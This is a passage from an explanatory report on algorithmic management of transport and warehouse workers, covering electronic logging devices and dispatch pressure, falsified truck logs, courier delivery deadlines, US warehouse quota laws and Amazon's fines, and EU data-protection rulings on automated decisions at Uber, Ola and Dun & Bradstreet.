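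Balthrop told Lockridge (2022), in *ELD Mandate*, that unsafe driving rose because a driver who sees 20 minutes left on a dashboard has every reason to hurry. In the loading example, after four hours at the dock, the driver has 9.5 hours of driving left at the planned 55 miles an hour but only 8.5 hours before the window closes. To finish in time, the driver would have to average about 61.5 miles an hour.

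Steve Bryan, head of the data firm Vigillo, disputed the finding on speeding in CCJ's *An alternative take on speeding violation rates under the ELD mandate*. He said speeding violations fell dramatically across the industry between the eight months before April 2018 and the eight months after. But more than three of his "before" months came after the mandate had started, and an industry-wide total does not separate companies that had just installed the devices from those that had used them for years. His figures are a reason for caution about the size of the increase, but the comparison between small and large companies is the better test.

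The US Department of Transportation later reported to Congress that the share of inspections with at least one hours violation fell from 1.19 per cent in December 2017 to 0.77 per cent in December 2021, according to FreightWaves' *DOT*. But the department could not isolate the effect on safety, because new hours rules, pandemic exemptions and a national drug-testing database all took effect in the same period.

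None of this research tests dispatch software. The largest changes were at companies with one truck, where the driver is often the owner and no employer's program assigns the loads. The big fleets most likely to use such programs were the comparison group. The research does suggest that a strict time limit can make drivers rush even without a dispatcher, and a program that plans close to the limit would leave them less slack.

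### What dispatchers do with the data

Levinson recounts in *‘Data Driven’ Review* that federal limits on truckers' hours date from the 1930s, and that drivers, employers and customers have evaded them ever since. The book under review, *Data Driven* (2022), is by Karen Levy, a sociologist who spent several years interviewing truckers and visiting truck stops, trade shows and trucking companies. Levy describes how the electronic logging device (ELD) changed both the log and the relationship between drivers and dispatchers. Companies often bought the device as part of a larger fleet-management system, which showed the dispatcher where each truck was and how many hours its driver had left.

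Before dispatchers could see a driver's remaining hours on screen, they largely had to take the driver's word about traffic, a delay or the need to stop. Drivers could use this to refuse an unreasonable run without an open argument. Now a driver who wants to stop early has to justify it when the screen shows hours remaining, and has no comparable figure for tiredness. As a result, drivers can come to be expected to drive the legal maximum.

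Some drivers have had the opposite experience. According to FreightWaves' summary of the Department of Transportation's report, they said that ELDs had stopped dispatchers from encouraging or forcing them to break the limits, and that better records had reduced errors in their pay. Both accounts can be true, because an ELD helps a driver refuse a demand to drive past the 11-hour limit but makes it harder to refuse a demand to drive the full 11 hours.

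Federal rules prohibit trucking companies, shippers, receivers and brokers from pressuring drivers to break safety regulations (U.S. Department of Transportation, 2026). The law also gives some protection to drivers who refuse illegal runs. Pressure to drive tired within the legal hours is much harder to prove from a log.

Correcting the data is also difficult. Drivers can ask FMCSA to review a government safety record through its DataQs website, upgraded in April 2026. But FMCSA cannot change the records in a company's own system, so a driver whose dispatcher sees the wrong hours has to ask the employer to correct them. Challenging a record has also depended on having staff to do it. According to research that Lockridge describes, companies with one truck challenged 23 of 15,935 crashes under a separate FMCSA programme for disputing responsibility for crashes, while those with more than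 5,000 trucks challenged 763 of 8,291.

### False logs

On 12 November 2026, the Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration (FMCSA) removed 133 electronic logging device (ELD) models from its list of registered devices, the most it had ever removed at once. It revoked 121 of them, and the providers withdrew the other 12. Lockridge (2026), in *FMCSA Removes 100-plus ELDs From its Certified Device Lisst*, reports the agency's allegations that some providers let companies phone a support line to erase driving time and invent rest periods while the truck was moving, and that they uploaded false logs during roadside inspections. Some logs showed trucks travelling at up to 130 miles an hour, a speed at which a 260-mile trip would appear to take two hours instead of the four it takes at 65.

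A dispatch program reading such a log would find two extra hours and might assign another load. "You had enough hours" would then accurately explain the program's decision, but the hours would be false. Overdrive's *FMCSA pulls another dozen ELDs from registry* reports that drivers at Extra Mile International, a fleet of about 200 trucks, stated in sworn declarations that their ELD came with an on-demand editing service that routinely gave them extra hours. A driver may welcome the extra pay, or may find that they can no longer refuse a load when they are really out of hours.

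It is uncertain how common false logs are. FreightWaves' *Inside DOT's New ELD Approval Overhaul, What Changed and Why It Matters* quotes roadside inspectors who say they find ELD fraud at least once or twice every shift. It also describes a Virginia crash that killed three people and involved a truck whose operator used a fictitious second driver to hide hours. Heavy Duty Trucking reports that inspectors at the 2026 International Roadcheck, an annual inspection campaign, ordered 146 drivers off the road for tampering, which accounted for 3.7 per cent of all driver violations that led to such orders. That figure probably understates the problem, because invented entries are hard to detect at the roadside.

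FleetOwner's *CVSA study links ELD tampering to higher crash rates and OOS violations* (2026) reports that companies with tampering citations had an estimated crash rate 55.7 per cent higher than others. The analysis used inspections from the 2026 Roadcheck and two years of crash records. It cannot show that the extra driving hours caused the crashes, because a company that falsifies logs may also neglect brake maintenance or driver training.

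Manufacturers have until now certified their own electronic logging devices (ELDs). FMCSA announced a multistep vetting process to replace self-certification but gave no timeline, according to Transport Topics' *FMCSA Toughens ELD Certification Process*. The American Trucking Associations, which represents trucking companies, wants independent certification. Since April 2026, inspection criteria have also required drivers to stop driving at once if tampering has made their logs false, according to Overdrive's *ELD tampering officially an out-of-service violation* (2026). That penalty falls first on the driver, who may not have chosen the device.

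### Waiting and pay

The strongest evidence that waiting itself is dangerous comes from a 2018 audit by the Department of Transportation's inspector general. The inspector general's office compared the time trucks spent at shippers and receivers with crash records, and estimated that a 15-minute increase in the average time at a facility raised the expected crash rate by 6.2 per cent. It also estimated that detention, the trucking term for excessive waiting at a dock, reduced drivers' earnings in one large part of the industry by $1.1 billion to $1.3 billion a year.

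The estimate is based on averages over many stops, so it does not show the added risk from one three-hour wait. The office also lacked data that separated normal loading from avoidable delay. FMCSA planned a larger study in 2023, with about 80 companies and 2,500 drivers. In 2024, the American Transportation Research Institute, the trucking industry's research body, analysed truck location data and found that detained trucks drove 14.6 per cent faster on average than others. This is consistent with drivers trying to make up lost time, although trucks that visit slow warehouses may also use different roads.

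Drivers also have a financial reason to hurry. FreightWaves points out that most long-distance drivers in the United States are paid by the mile, which rewards them for driving as much as they can. At an assumed 60 cents a mile and 55 miles an hour, the trip in the loading example pays $346.50. That is about $29 for each hour since 06:00 if loading takes one hour, and about $23 if it takes four, ignoring the legal limit. Longer loading lowers the driver's hourly pay whether a person or a program assigned the load.

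How drivers are paid can affect how long they work. Kudo and Belzer (2019), in *Safe rates and unpaid labour*, analysed a national survey of long-haul drivers and found that those paid for non-driving work tended to work fewer hours. In the EU, Regulation 561/2006 forbids companies from linking drivers' pay to distance, speed of delivery or the amount of goods carried if this would endanger road safety or encourage drivers to break the rules.

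Earlier in this chain, dispatch software determines which driver goes to the slow dock, how much loading time to allow, and how close to the legal limit the trip will run. Researchers could test the software's effect by comparing similar trips that have the same pay rate and docks but different planned margins below the legal limit. The studies of ELDs and detention do not make this comparison, so they provide stronger support for paying for waiting time and shortening it than for any particular change to the software.

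### Couriers' deadlines

Most couriers work outside these limits. The EU driving rules do not cover bicycles, mopeds or small vans on local rounds, and the US rules generally apply only to vehicles of about 4.5 tonnes or more. Self-employed couriers usually have no legal limit on their working time either. The Platform Work Directive does require platforms to assess the safety risks that automated systems pose to couriers they employ.

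Delivery deadlines and pay per drop both reward speed, so their effects are hard to separate. Christie and Ward, of University College London, surveyed more than 200 UK drivers and riders in the gig economy and interviewed others for *The health and safety risks for people who drive for work in the gig economy* (2019). Of those surveyed, about four in ten had been in a collision that damaged their vehicle, and about one in ten had been in a collision that injured someone. Interviewees described hurrying because they were paid per delivery, and working when tired. The survey had no comparison group of hourly-paid couriers, and people who had crashed may have been more likely to respond.

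Chinese evidence focuses more on the deadlines. In 2020, the magazine *Renwu* published an investigation into couriers for the two largest platforms, Meituan and Ele.me. Meituan's maximum time for a three-kilometre delivery had fallen from an hour in 2016 to 45 minutes in 2017 and 38 minutes in 2018. Couriers described riding against traffic and running red lights to keep up. The investigation also cited Shanghai police figures showing that a delivery rider was killed or injured about every two and a half days in the first half of 2017. The number of couriers was also growing fast, so these totals do not show that shorter deadlines made each delivery more dangerous.

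The account does explain how deadlines could shrink without anyone deciding that couriers should break the law. If a program learns delivery times from past trips, and couriers run red lights to meet a tight deadline, their faster times can lead the program to set an even tighter one. A courier who asks why an order allows only 30 minutes could be told accurately that couriers usually complete the trip in that time, and still not learn that some of them ran red lights to do it.

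### Meituan's longer deadlines and forced log-outs

Meituan responded within days of the investigation by promising couriers eight minutes of flexibility on each order and more time in bad weather. In September 2021, it published its method for setting delivery times. The program makes one prediction with a trained model and three others from simpler information, such as the distance and the stages of the delivery, and uses the longest:

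$$\text{promised time} = \max(T_{\text{model}},\ T_1,\ T_2,\ T_3)$$

If the model predicts 31 minutes and the other estimates are 34, 36 and 33, the customer and the courier are both given 36. Using the longest estimate limits the damage from an overoptimistic model if at least one of the other estimates isn't based on the same hurried trips. Meituan also began replacing exact arrival times with a range, so a courier who arrives a few minutes after the middle of the range is not late.

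The publication gives couriers general notice of how the program chooses among four numbers, but a courier with an impossible order would need to see those numbers for that order.

In early 2024, China's labour ministry told platforms to set limits on working time and to stop sending orders for a period to workers who reached them. Meituan then introduced a fatigue warning after eight hours of deliveries in a day and a forced log-out after 12. In 2025, the company said it would phase out fines for late deliveries by the end of that year.

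A 12-hour limit is long, and a courier can work past it by switching apps, for example by working eight hours on one platform and seven on another. If the limit counts only time with an order in hand, waiting outside restaurants would lengthen the day further. Couriers who work such hours because each delivery pays little will see the log-out as a loss of income.

No one has yet shown whether any of these changes has reduced crashes or exhaustion. A fall in late deliveries or customer complaints would not show this, because a longer deadline makes more deliveries punctual even if couriers ride exactly as before. Meituan could find out by introducing a change in some cities before others and comparing couriers' injuries per kilometre and their total working hours across all apps. To separate the effect of deadlines from that of pay, it would have to change only one at a time.

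## Warehouse work rates and the laws that require them in writing

Warehouse software uses a picker's scans to calculate an hourly rate and log the gaps between scans. Several US states now require employers to put the expected rate in writing. The best-known case under these laws involves Amazon, which says it has no fixed quotas.

### How scans become a rate

Cheon and Erickson (2025), in *Fulfillment of the Work Games*, followed three online communities of Amazon warehouse workers between 2020 and 2022 and interviewed 16 of their members, each from a different US warehouse. Workers scan their badges at the start of a shift, and from then on the system logs each item and shelf they scan and the time between scans.

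In the online discussions, workers said the standard for a newly hired picker was a little over 200 items an hour, or about 18 seconds an item. They said the expectation in peak season was 420 an hour, or under nine seconds an item.

The pace a picker needs also depends on which hours count toward the rate. One worker said that the calculation included a 15-minute break. To average 200 items an hour over four hours that include such a break, a picker has to scan 800 in three hours and 45 minutes, or about 213 an hour.

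The system records long gaps between scans as "time off task". Interviewees said that three to five minutes without a scan could require an explanation, and one said that more than two hours meant instant dismissal. The system doesn't record the cause of a gap, so a stopped conveyor, a scanner that has logged itself out and a trip to the toilet all look the same. Some jobs, such as restocking packing stations or training a colleague, produce no scans at all, so someone has to enter a code by hand to show that the worker was busy.

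Managers decide whether to accept the worker's account of a gap and clear the entry, or to give a warning. Two interviewees said good relations with managers helped keep their records accurate.

### What workers know about their rates

Amazon did not tell some of the interviewees about the tracking when they started. One worked it out in the first week, after wondering how managers knew the package count they quoted. Many turned to online forums for answers. Screens at some workstations displayed a live rate, but seeing the rate doesn't tell a worker how low it can fall before a manager steps in. One picker said that reaching 99.6 per cent of the expected rate still counted as underperforming if the manager saw no good excuse.

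Workers also found ways to improve their numbers. Pickers with a widely spread route would log out for five minutes so the system would give it to someone else, then log back in for a better one. One worker printed the barcodes for items and shelves and scanned them while standing still. A stower with ten copies of a book would scan one copy and the shelf ten times, then put all ten away together. Others asked a neighbour to scan an item for them while they were away.

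Some of these tricks save pointless walking, but they make the rate a worse measure of work. They can also harm colleagues, because someone else gets the abandoned route and inflated rates raise the standard in any comparison. Cheon and Erickson call them "work games". The term comes from the sociologist Michael Burawoy, who saw that factory workers made dull work bearable by competing to beat their targets, which also served their employer. The interviewees came from online forums and most were in their twenties, so the study cannot show how common any of this is.

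### When a ranking acts as a quota

With a threshold tied to the team's median, as in the earlier example, every picker can pass if their rates are close enough, but this is impossible when an employer warns a fixed share of its staff. A hypothetical warehouse with 400 pickers that warns the slowest 5 per cent each week will warn twenty people however fast the whole group works. If the fastest of those twenty scans 180 items an hour, a picker has to scan more than 180 to avoid a warning. If everyone then speeds up by 10 per cent, the cut-off rises to 198 and the same twenty people are warned again. Each cut-off works as a quota for that week, even though nobody has written it down.

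The employer can disclose the share of workers it warns, the group it compares, how it treats breaks and faults, and the recent cut-offs, even though it can't announce next week's cut-off. A picker averaging 185 who learns that the last three cut-offs were 176, 180 and 183 can see that the margin is shrinking.

### Pace and injury at Amazon

In December 2024, the Democratic majority staff of the US Senate's health and labour committee (HELP), then chaired by Bernie Sanders, published a report on Amazon, *The “Injury-Productivity Trade-off”* (2024). It drew on two internal studies that Amazon did after injuries surged in 2019, according to Insurance Journal's *Amazon Ignored Its Own Worker Safety Studies, Senate Report Says* (2024).

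Project Soteria, which began in 2020, examined two temporary pandemic policies at Amazon, which had given workers more time off and stopped disciplining those who missed speed requirements. ABC News' *Senate report alleges Amazon rejected warehouse safety recommendations due to productivity concerns* recounts that the project's staff found both policies lowered the risk of injury and asked Amazon to make them permanent. Company leaders refused, citing possible harm to productivity, and told the staff to work on improving productivity instead.

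Amazon's pause in disciplining workers for slow work during the pandemic provides the most useful evidence on whether the threat of discipline makes fast work more dangerous. But the pandemic also changed who came to work and what customers ordered, among other things. The evidence would be much stronger if Amazon had paused discipline at some warehouses and kept it at similar ones.

In 2021, Project Elderwand estimated how many repetitive movements a picker could make in a ten-hour shift before the risk of lower-back injury increased. The limit was 1,940, according to The Washington Post's *Senate probe finds Amazon manipulated workplace injury data*. The Senate committee reported that Amazon never adopted rules to keep workers below the limit, because of the possible effect on "customer experience", and that workers said they regularly exceeded it.

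Spread over ten hours, the limit is 194 movements an hour. If each pick involves one such movement, a new picker's standard of just over 200 items an hour slightly exceeds it, and the peak-season figure of 420 is more than twice as high. The comparison is rough, because lifting a heavy box from a low shelf strains the back more than picking up a paperback at waist height.

The committee also compared Amazon with its competitors. RetailWire's *Senate Investigation Alleges Amazon Ignored Alarming Injury Warnings* (2024) reports that Amazon's warehouses recorded 30 per cent more injuries than the industry average in 2023, and that its workers were twice as likely to be hurt as other warehouse workers. The two figures are compatible if the average includes Amazon. For example, if Amazon had half the industry's workers and twice the injury rate of everyone else, its rate would be a third above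 the average. Neither figure isolates the effect of work pace, because warehouses also differ in their goods, robots and record-keeping.

Amazon called the report's main premise fundamentally flawed and said that the committee had twisted information to support a false narrative. Five months earlier, after a yearlong hearing, Judge Stephen Pfeifer had vacated Washington State's citations against the company for a hazardous pace of work. According to Amazon's account of the ruling in Claims Journal (2024), the judge found that the state did not have enough evidence for its allegations. The state said it would appeal.

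That ruling deserves weight because each side could challenge the other's evidence, which a report by committee staff doesn't allow. But a judge can find the evidence insufficient without finding the pace safe. Together, the internal studies give good reason to suspect that speed requirements contribute to injuries, but not a reliable estimate of how many.

### What the quota laws require

California passed the first of these laws, AB 701, in 2021. Since January 2022, it has applied to employers with at least 100 workers at one warehouse or 1,000 across the state. It defines a quota as a required speed or amount of work that a worker can be penalized for missing. When they hire a worker, employers must describe each quota in writing, including the number of tasks per hour and any possible discipline for missing it, according to the California Department of Industrial Relations' *Labor Commissioner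 Cites Amazon Nearly $6 Million* (2024).

KQED's *California Fines Amazon Nearly $6 Million for Breaking Warehouse Worker Safety Rules* explains that employers may not set speeds that are dangerous or that keep workers from using the bathroom or taking meal and rest breaks. They also may not punish a worker for missing an undisclosed quota, which gives the worker a defence even when the quota is reasonable.

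Under AB 701, workers who believe that a quota made them miss breaks or violate safety rules can request their own work speed data for the past 90 days. The employer has 21 days to respond. A picker could use the data to identify, for example, twenty minutes when a scanner failed. The law also covers companies that control working conditions through a staffing agency, so an agency picker can send the request to the warehouse that set the rate.

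By mid-2024, Minnesota, New York, Oregon and Washington had passed similar laws, according to Athrappully (2024). New York's and Minnesota's took effect in 2023, Washington's in July 2024 and Oregon's in January 2025. Some go further than California's on points that matter for rankings. New York and Washington let workers request combined speed data for similar employees at the same site, which could show a picker how the group's speed has changed. Washington also requires employers to tell workers about a changed quota before applying it.

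An employer that ranks workers each week can't easily give them advance notice of the cut-off. If the law treats that cut-off as a quota, the employer has to set it in advance or stop disciplining workers for missing it.

There is no equivalent federal law. Senator Edward Markey introduced the Warehouse Worker Protection Act in May 2024 and a bipartisan version that September (Senator Markey's office, 2024), but neither passed. The bill would have required written notice of quotas and banned those that rely on constant, intrusive surveillance.

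### Amazon's case in California

In May 2024, California's Labor Commissioner fined Amazon $4.7 million for a warehouse in Moreno Valley and $1.2 million for one in Redlands, both east of Los Angeles. Sun Journal describes the total as the largest fine under the quota law up to then. According to CalMatters (2024), the commissioner's office found that Amazon had failed to give workers written notice of their quotas, so some were disciplined without knowing why. Carrie Stone, a worker quoted by CalMatters, said anyone who missed the rate was written up or verbally coached.

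Jobs & Hire's *Amazon Busted with Over 59,000 Labor Law Violations* (2024) reports 59,017 violations, which works out to a penalty of exactly $100 each. The violations affected nearly 3,000 workers between October 2023 and March 2024, an average of about 20 violations and just under $2,000 in penalties per worker. This is a modest sum for a company of Amazon's size.

Amazon replied that "we don't have fixed quotas" (Fortune, 2024). It said it judged individual performance over a long period and in relation to the whole site. Labor Commissioner Lilia García-Brower answered in Insurance Journal (2024) that this "peer-to-peer system" was exactly what the law was meant to prevent.

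Amazon's argument has some support in the wording of AB 701, which refers to a specified speed or a quantified number of tasks. A comparison over several months specifies neither, and a worker who has one bad day may face no consequences. But the commissioner's reading fits the purpose of the law better. If a low ranking can lead to discipline, workers have to keep up with some speed whether or not the company states it. Otherwise, an employer could avoid the duty to disclose by replacing a number with a percentile. Amazon's disciplinary records would settle the question. If warnings cluster just below a particular rate, the site has a quota in practice. Amazon's description is more credible if workers with the same rate get different results for reasons that managers can document.

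Amazon appealed, and García-Brower told the Los Angeles Times (2024) that the office would defend the citations at a hearing, which had not yet taken place as of June 2024. The citations show how California's regulator interprets the law, but a court may not agree about rankings.

### The French decision on scanner data

France approached the same kind of tracking through data protection law. In December 2023, its data protection authority, the CNIL, fined Amazon's French warehouse company €32 million. CNIL's *Employee monitoring* (2024) describes three indicators that the authority considered unlawful:

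- "Stow Machine Gun" flagged an item scanned less than 1.25 seconds after the previous one.
- "Idle time" flagged ten minutes or more without a scan.
- "Latency under ten minutes" recorded interruptions of between one and ten minutes.

The CNIL fined Amazon for how closely it watched its workers, objecting that employees might have to justify every pause, however short. It accepted that Amazon needed scanners to run its warehouses and did not rule against its performance targets.

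Amazon said the first indicator, the speed signal, caught errors, since a worker who stows items too fast may put them in the wrong place. A warehouse might also want such a check to catch tricks like scanning one book ten times. Even so, Amazon said it would switch off the speed signal and raise the threshold for the idle-time alert from 10 to 30 minutes, according to SecurityWeek.

On 23 December 2025, the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court, found all three indicators lawful and cut Amazon's fine to €15 million, PPC Land reports. It reasoned that the speed signal did not require anyone to work faster, that the idle alert came only after more than ten minutes, and that the third indicator covered only the moments around scheduled breaks. The ruling leaves Amazon free to reverse the changes it had announced.

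The French court upheld the CNIL's objection to keeping every indicator for 31 days, because Amazon had not shown why it needed them all that long. The CNIL had suggested that live data and weekly totals would be enough to assess and train staff. But a worker who disputes a 12-minute gap needs the original entry, which a weekly total would not show. California gives workers access to 90 days of speed data, nearly three times the period the French court found excessive. An employer could meet both concerns by deleting most detailed records quickly and keeping those used to support a warning until the worker has had time to challenge it.

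Amazon did not contest another finding, that until April 2020 it had not made sure temporary agency workers received its privacy policy before the scanners began collecting their data.

### California's rules on automated discipline

California has since added a law on decisions based on such data. Governor Gavin Newsom, who vetoed a predecessor, SB 7, in 2025, signed SB 947, the No Robo Bosses Act, on 30 September 2026. It takes effect on 1 July 2027 and bars employers from relying solely on automated systems to discipline or dismiss employees. According to Xinhua's *California governor signs laws to protect workers from AI risks* (2026), if an employer relies primarily on such a system, a person must corroborate the decision with other information. Bot Mutiny's *California signs No Robo Bosses Act limiting AI firings* (2026) lists managers' evaluations, peer reviews and personnel files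 as examples.

The employee must then receive written notice that the employer primarily used an automated system, a description of the data involved, and the name of a person who can explain the decision further. For a picker, this is closer to an individual explanation than anything in AB 701, which mainly requires general notice of the quota.

Legislators weakened the bill before passing it. An earlier version would have let workers request a copy of up to 12 months of their data, but the final law entitles employees only to a description of it (CalMatters, *SB 947*, 2026). A description such as "scan rate and time off task" might satisfy that requirement without revealing a false entry, so a warehouse worker would still need AB 701 to get the figures. The legislature also replaced "worker" with "employee", dropped deactivation from the bill, and removed a provision letting workers sue.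 The Labor Commissioner and public prosecutors can enforce the law, with a penalty of $500 per violation. A union contract can waive the law.

Much will depend on how "primarily" is interpreted, because a manager who approves every warning on a ranked list may say the list was only one factor. The duty to corroborate also does not require the manager to question the ranking itself. If an employee's file already contains three warnings based on data from the same scanner, a fourth could look well supported even though all four share the same error.

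CDF Labor Law's *Robots Can Recommend, But Real People Must Pull the Trigger* (2026) notes that SB 947 adds to existing state regulations. Since October 2025, rules from California's Civil Rights Council have applied discrimination law to automated employment decisions and required employers to keep the related records for four years. From 1 January 2027, the state privacy agency's rules will require businesses to give notice and answer requests for information when technology replaces or substantially replaces human judgement in decisions such as dismissal. A warehouse where managers use their own judgement in these decisions may fall outside the privacy rules but still come under SB 947.

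### Whether written quotas have changed the work

There is little evidence so far that written disclosure has lowered rates, prevented injuries or reduced discipline in any state. The documented changes at Amazon had other causes. The company announced looser scanner alerts in France after a regulator called the existing ones unlawful, and it paused discipline over work speed during the pandemic under its own temporary policy.

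Telling a picker in writing to scan 200 items an hour does not make that pace safer, but disclosure could help indirectly. A worker who has both the quota and 90 days of speed data can show that meeting the quota left no time for a break, and a union could use the same figures to negotiate a lower rate. Disclosure could also protect workers from discipline under a secret standard, if they know about the disclosure rule and are willing to use it against their employer.

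The states adopted their laws at different times, so researchers could compare injuries at similar warehouses before and after each law took effect. California alone would make a poor test because its law took effect while employers were still ending their pandemic policies, which Project Soteria suggests could itself have raised injuries. Researchers would also have to check that workers received the notices. According to the Labor Commissioner, thousands of workers at the Moreno Valley and Redlands warehouses still had not received them almost two years after California's law took effect, so researchers cannot use those warehouses' injury records to measure the effect of disclosure.

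## What data protection law has made platforms disclose

California's quota law entitles warehouse pickers to 90 days of data on their work speed. In the EU, the GDPR entitles workers to a copy of nearly all the personal data an organisation holds about them, including ratings, locations and fraud scores. But the organisation has to explain how its software reached a decision only if that decision falls under Article 22. Uber has spent years arguing in Dutch courts that Article 22 does not cover its decisions.

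### What workers can ask for, and when

Articles 13 and 14 set out what an organisation must disclose without being asked. Article 13 applies when it collects data from the workers themselves, as a courier app does. Article 14 applies when the data come from elsewhere, for example when an agency receives scan rates from a warehouse. An organisation that makes automated decisions covered by Article 22 must say so and give "meaningful information about the logic involved" and the likely consequences. Platforms usually provide this information in a general privacy policy.

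Article 15 lets workers make a subject access request, a legal demand for a copy of the personal data an organisation holds about them. The organisation normally has a month to reply. It must also supply the information about automated decisions again, though by then the worker may have lost their account. If the copy contains a mistake, the worker can demand a correction under Article 16.

Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision that relies solely on automated processing and has legal or similarly significant effects. It allows such decisions if they are necessary for a contract with the person, if the law authorises them, or if the person has explicitly consented. A platform that relies on contract or consent must still let the worker obtain human intervention, give their side and contest the decision.

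A right to an explanation appears only in a recital, a part of the law's introduction that guides how courts read it, and not in these articles. Metikoš (2023), in *Leg het me nog één keer uit*, recounts that some scholars therefore thought organisations had to describe only how a system works in general, while others replied that people cannot contest a decision without knowing the reasons for it.

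The table applies the rules to a courier, as the Dutch appeal court later read them.

| What happened | Copy of the data? | Explanation of the logic? |
|---|---|---|
| Software closed the account and nobody reviewed it | Yes | Yes |
| Software flagged the account, and an employee approved the flag without investigating | Yes | Yes |
| Software flagged the account, and a qualified employee heard the courier's side and decided | Yes | No |
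| Software changed the order of help topics in the courier's app | Yes | No, because the effect is trivial |

### The 2021 judgments

The main test of these rights took place in Amsterdam, where Uber has its European headquarters. Drivers from Britain and one from Portugal sued Uber and Ola, an Indian ride-hailing company. Most of the drivers belonged to the App Drivers & Couriers Union (ADCU), and the campaign group Worker Info Exchange supported them. The district court decided three cases in March 2021, and *The Ola & Uber judgments* (Gellert, van Bekkum and Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2021) analyses them.

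In two of the cases, drivers sought access to their data, partly to prove that the companies controlled them as employers would. Both companies called the requests an abuse of the right of access, and Uber objected that the drivers were gathering evidence for lawsuits and building a shared database to strengthen their bargaining power. The court rejected the argument because in principle people do not have to justify a request for their own data, according to Computer Weekly's *Uber and Ola ordered to hand over more data to drivers*. According to Fountain Court Chambers, a group of barristers, the data Uber had to disclose included individual ratings and data on the alleged fraud behind deactivations, and the data Ola had to disclose included drivers' earning profiles and "fraud probability scores".

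The drivers had less success obtaining explanations. The court found that they had not shown that Uber's matching of drivers to passengers affected them significantly, and it reached the same conclusion on Ola's trip assignment, earning profiles and detection of irregularities. The exception was a system that automatically deducted money from Ola drivers for rides it classed as invalid. The court ordered Ola to tell drivers the main criteria and the role each played, so they could check whether a deduction was correct. As far as Gellert and colleagues knew, no court in Europe had ordered such an explanation before.

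In the third case, Uber had deactivated drivers for alleged fraud. It told the court that its software only produced a warning and that a team of employees then made the decision. The drivers did not dispute this, and Dutch civil courts treat an undisputed statement as proven. The court therefore concluded that the decisions were not solely automated, and Uber did not have to explain them.

A month later, the same court ordered Uber to reinstate a different group of drivers under Article 22, according to UK Human Rights Blog's *Amsterdam Court orders reinstatement of Uber drivers dismissed by algorithm* (2021). The court ruled by default because Uber failed to appear, so the order is weak evidence of how courts apply Article 22 when a company defends itself.

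### The appeal rulings of April 2023

On 4 April 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal overturned most of the findings against the drivers. It disagreed with the district court about what makes an effect significant. The appeal court reasoned that Uber's pricing system applies to every passenger a driver carries, so its successive decisions together determine the driver's income. For example, a driver might not notice if a system underpaid them by €1 a trip, but over 40 trips a week and 48 weeks a year they would lose €1,920.

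In TaxiPoint's *Uber and Ola Cabs lose fresh data rights ruling*, the drivers' lawyer, Anton Ekker, listed the processes that the court brought under Article 22: assigning rides, calculating prices, rating drivers, calculating fraud probability scores, and deactivating accounts on suspicion of fraud.

On deactivation, the court examined what Uber's employees had done. According to BDK Advokati's *Uber judgment*, software checked for fraud using dozens of rules, and two members of Uber's risk team then reviewed the case under internal protocols that required them to consider other facts. Uber did not show how the employees had influenced the decisions, what qualifications they had, or that anyone had contacted three of the four drivers. The court found that the human review of those three cases was not "much more than a purely symbolic act".

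The fourth driver lost. Uber had interviewed that driver before closing the account, and the court accepted this as a sign of real human involvement. Uber's message to that driver had also described the suspected behaviour, while the other three had received no details.

Both companies argued that explanations would expose trade secrets, and Uber added that fraudsters could use them to avoid detection. Publishing exact thresholds does create that risk, because a driver who learns that the software flags detours of more than 20 per cent can stay just below the limit. But the court held that this risk did not justify withholding everything, because the companies could give partial information that still protected their secrets.

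The rulings required the companies to disclose the factors in each type of decision and their relative weight "at an aggregate level", in enough detail for drivers to understand the reasons. The court also ordered them to release their internal profiles of drivers, including performance tags. According to WageIndicator's *April 2023*, Uber had a month to comply. The court also ruled that PDF files did not meet the separate right to receive data in a machine-readable form, which matters because a union can't easily combine thousands of trips from hundreds of PDFs.

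Like a general notice, though, aggregate weights do not show why a particular trip went to someone else.

### The penalty for an incomplete answer

Six months later, two of the drivers returned to court because Uber had not explained how its software had led to their deactivation. ADCU's *Uber ordered to pay €584,000 in penalties* reports that Uber had only provided more information about the human review, which the appeal court had already dismissed as symbolic. It had disclosed nothing meaningful about the profiling, or about the factors and logic behind the automated part of the decision.

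On 5 October 2023, the district court ruled that Uber owed €584,000 in penalties, plus €4,000 for each further day of delay. At that rate, €584,000 covers 146 days. The judge wrote that Uber might be deliberately withholding information to protect its business model, and refused to cap the penalties. The description of Uber's answer comes from the opposing side, but Eurofound's *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights* (2023) independently records the ruling and the amount.

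By then the two drivers had won an appeal and a second judgment, but they still did not know why the software had flagged them. They had been deactivated between 2018 and 2020, so an explanation would have come too late to prevent their loss of income.

### What counts as meaningful information

In 2025, the Court of Justice of the EU (CJEU) settled much of the argument about what an explanation must contain. The case began when a mobile operator in Austria refused a customer, known as CK, a €10-a-month phone contract on the basis of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. When CK asked for the logic behind the assessment, Dun & Bradstreet replied that it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting". It also sent her a score that showed very good credit, although the assessment behind the refusal had found the opposite.

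An expert appointed by the Austrian court thought CK needed her data, the mathematical formula, the value she had received for each factor, and the ranges of data that would have produced the same value. The expert also wanted Dun & Bradstreet to list other scores it had calculated with the same rule in the surrounding year, so that CK could check the answer.

The CJEU held in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) that Article 15 gives people a right to an explanation of how an automated decision-making system worked and of the result it produced. The organisation must describe the "procedure and principles actually applied" so that the person can understand which of their data it used and how. Neither a complex formula nor a description of every step meets this standard, because neither is concise and intelligible. An organisation also cannot refuse to explain because its system is too complicated.

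The words "actually applied" mean that a plausible explanation is not enough. If Dun & Bradstreet's real assessment differed from the "equal weighting" it described, the company has to explain how it reached the real assessment.

The court also suggested that a counterfactual explanation could be enough, telling people how far a change in their data would have altered the result. A courier might learn, for example, that delivering 94 per cent of orders on time instead of 91 would have moved them into the earlier booking group. This suits a score with a threshold, but it is less helpful if the result depended mainly on other couriers.

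An organisation that believes an explanation would reveal trade secrets or other people's data must give the disputed information to the regulator or court, which decides how much the person may see. Austrian law had generally denied access that would compromise a trade secret, but the judges ruled that countries may not decide such cases in advance. The procedure could help the picker whose rate fell below a moving median, since a judge could check the colleagues' figures without showing them to the picker.

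The remedy is slow, however. CK won a final judgment in October 2019, but the CJEU did not explain what that judgment required until February 2025. The CJEU's ruling also concerns decisions covered by Article 22, so it clarified what an explanation must contain but did not extend the right to an explanation to cover decisions in which a person plays a real part.

### The Dutch fine

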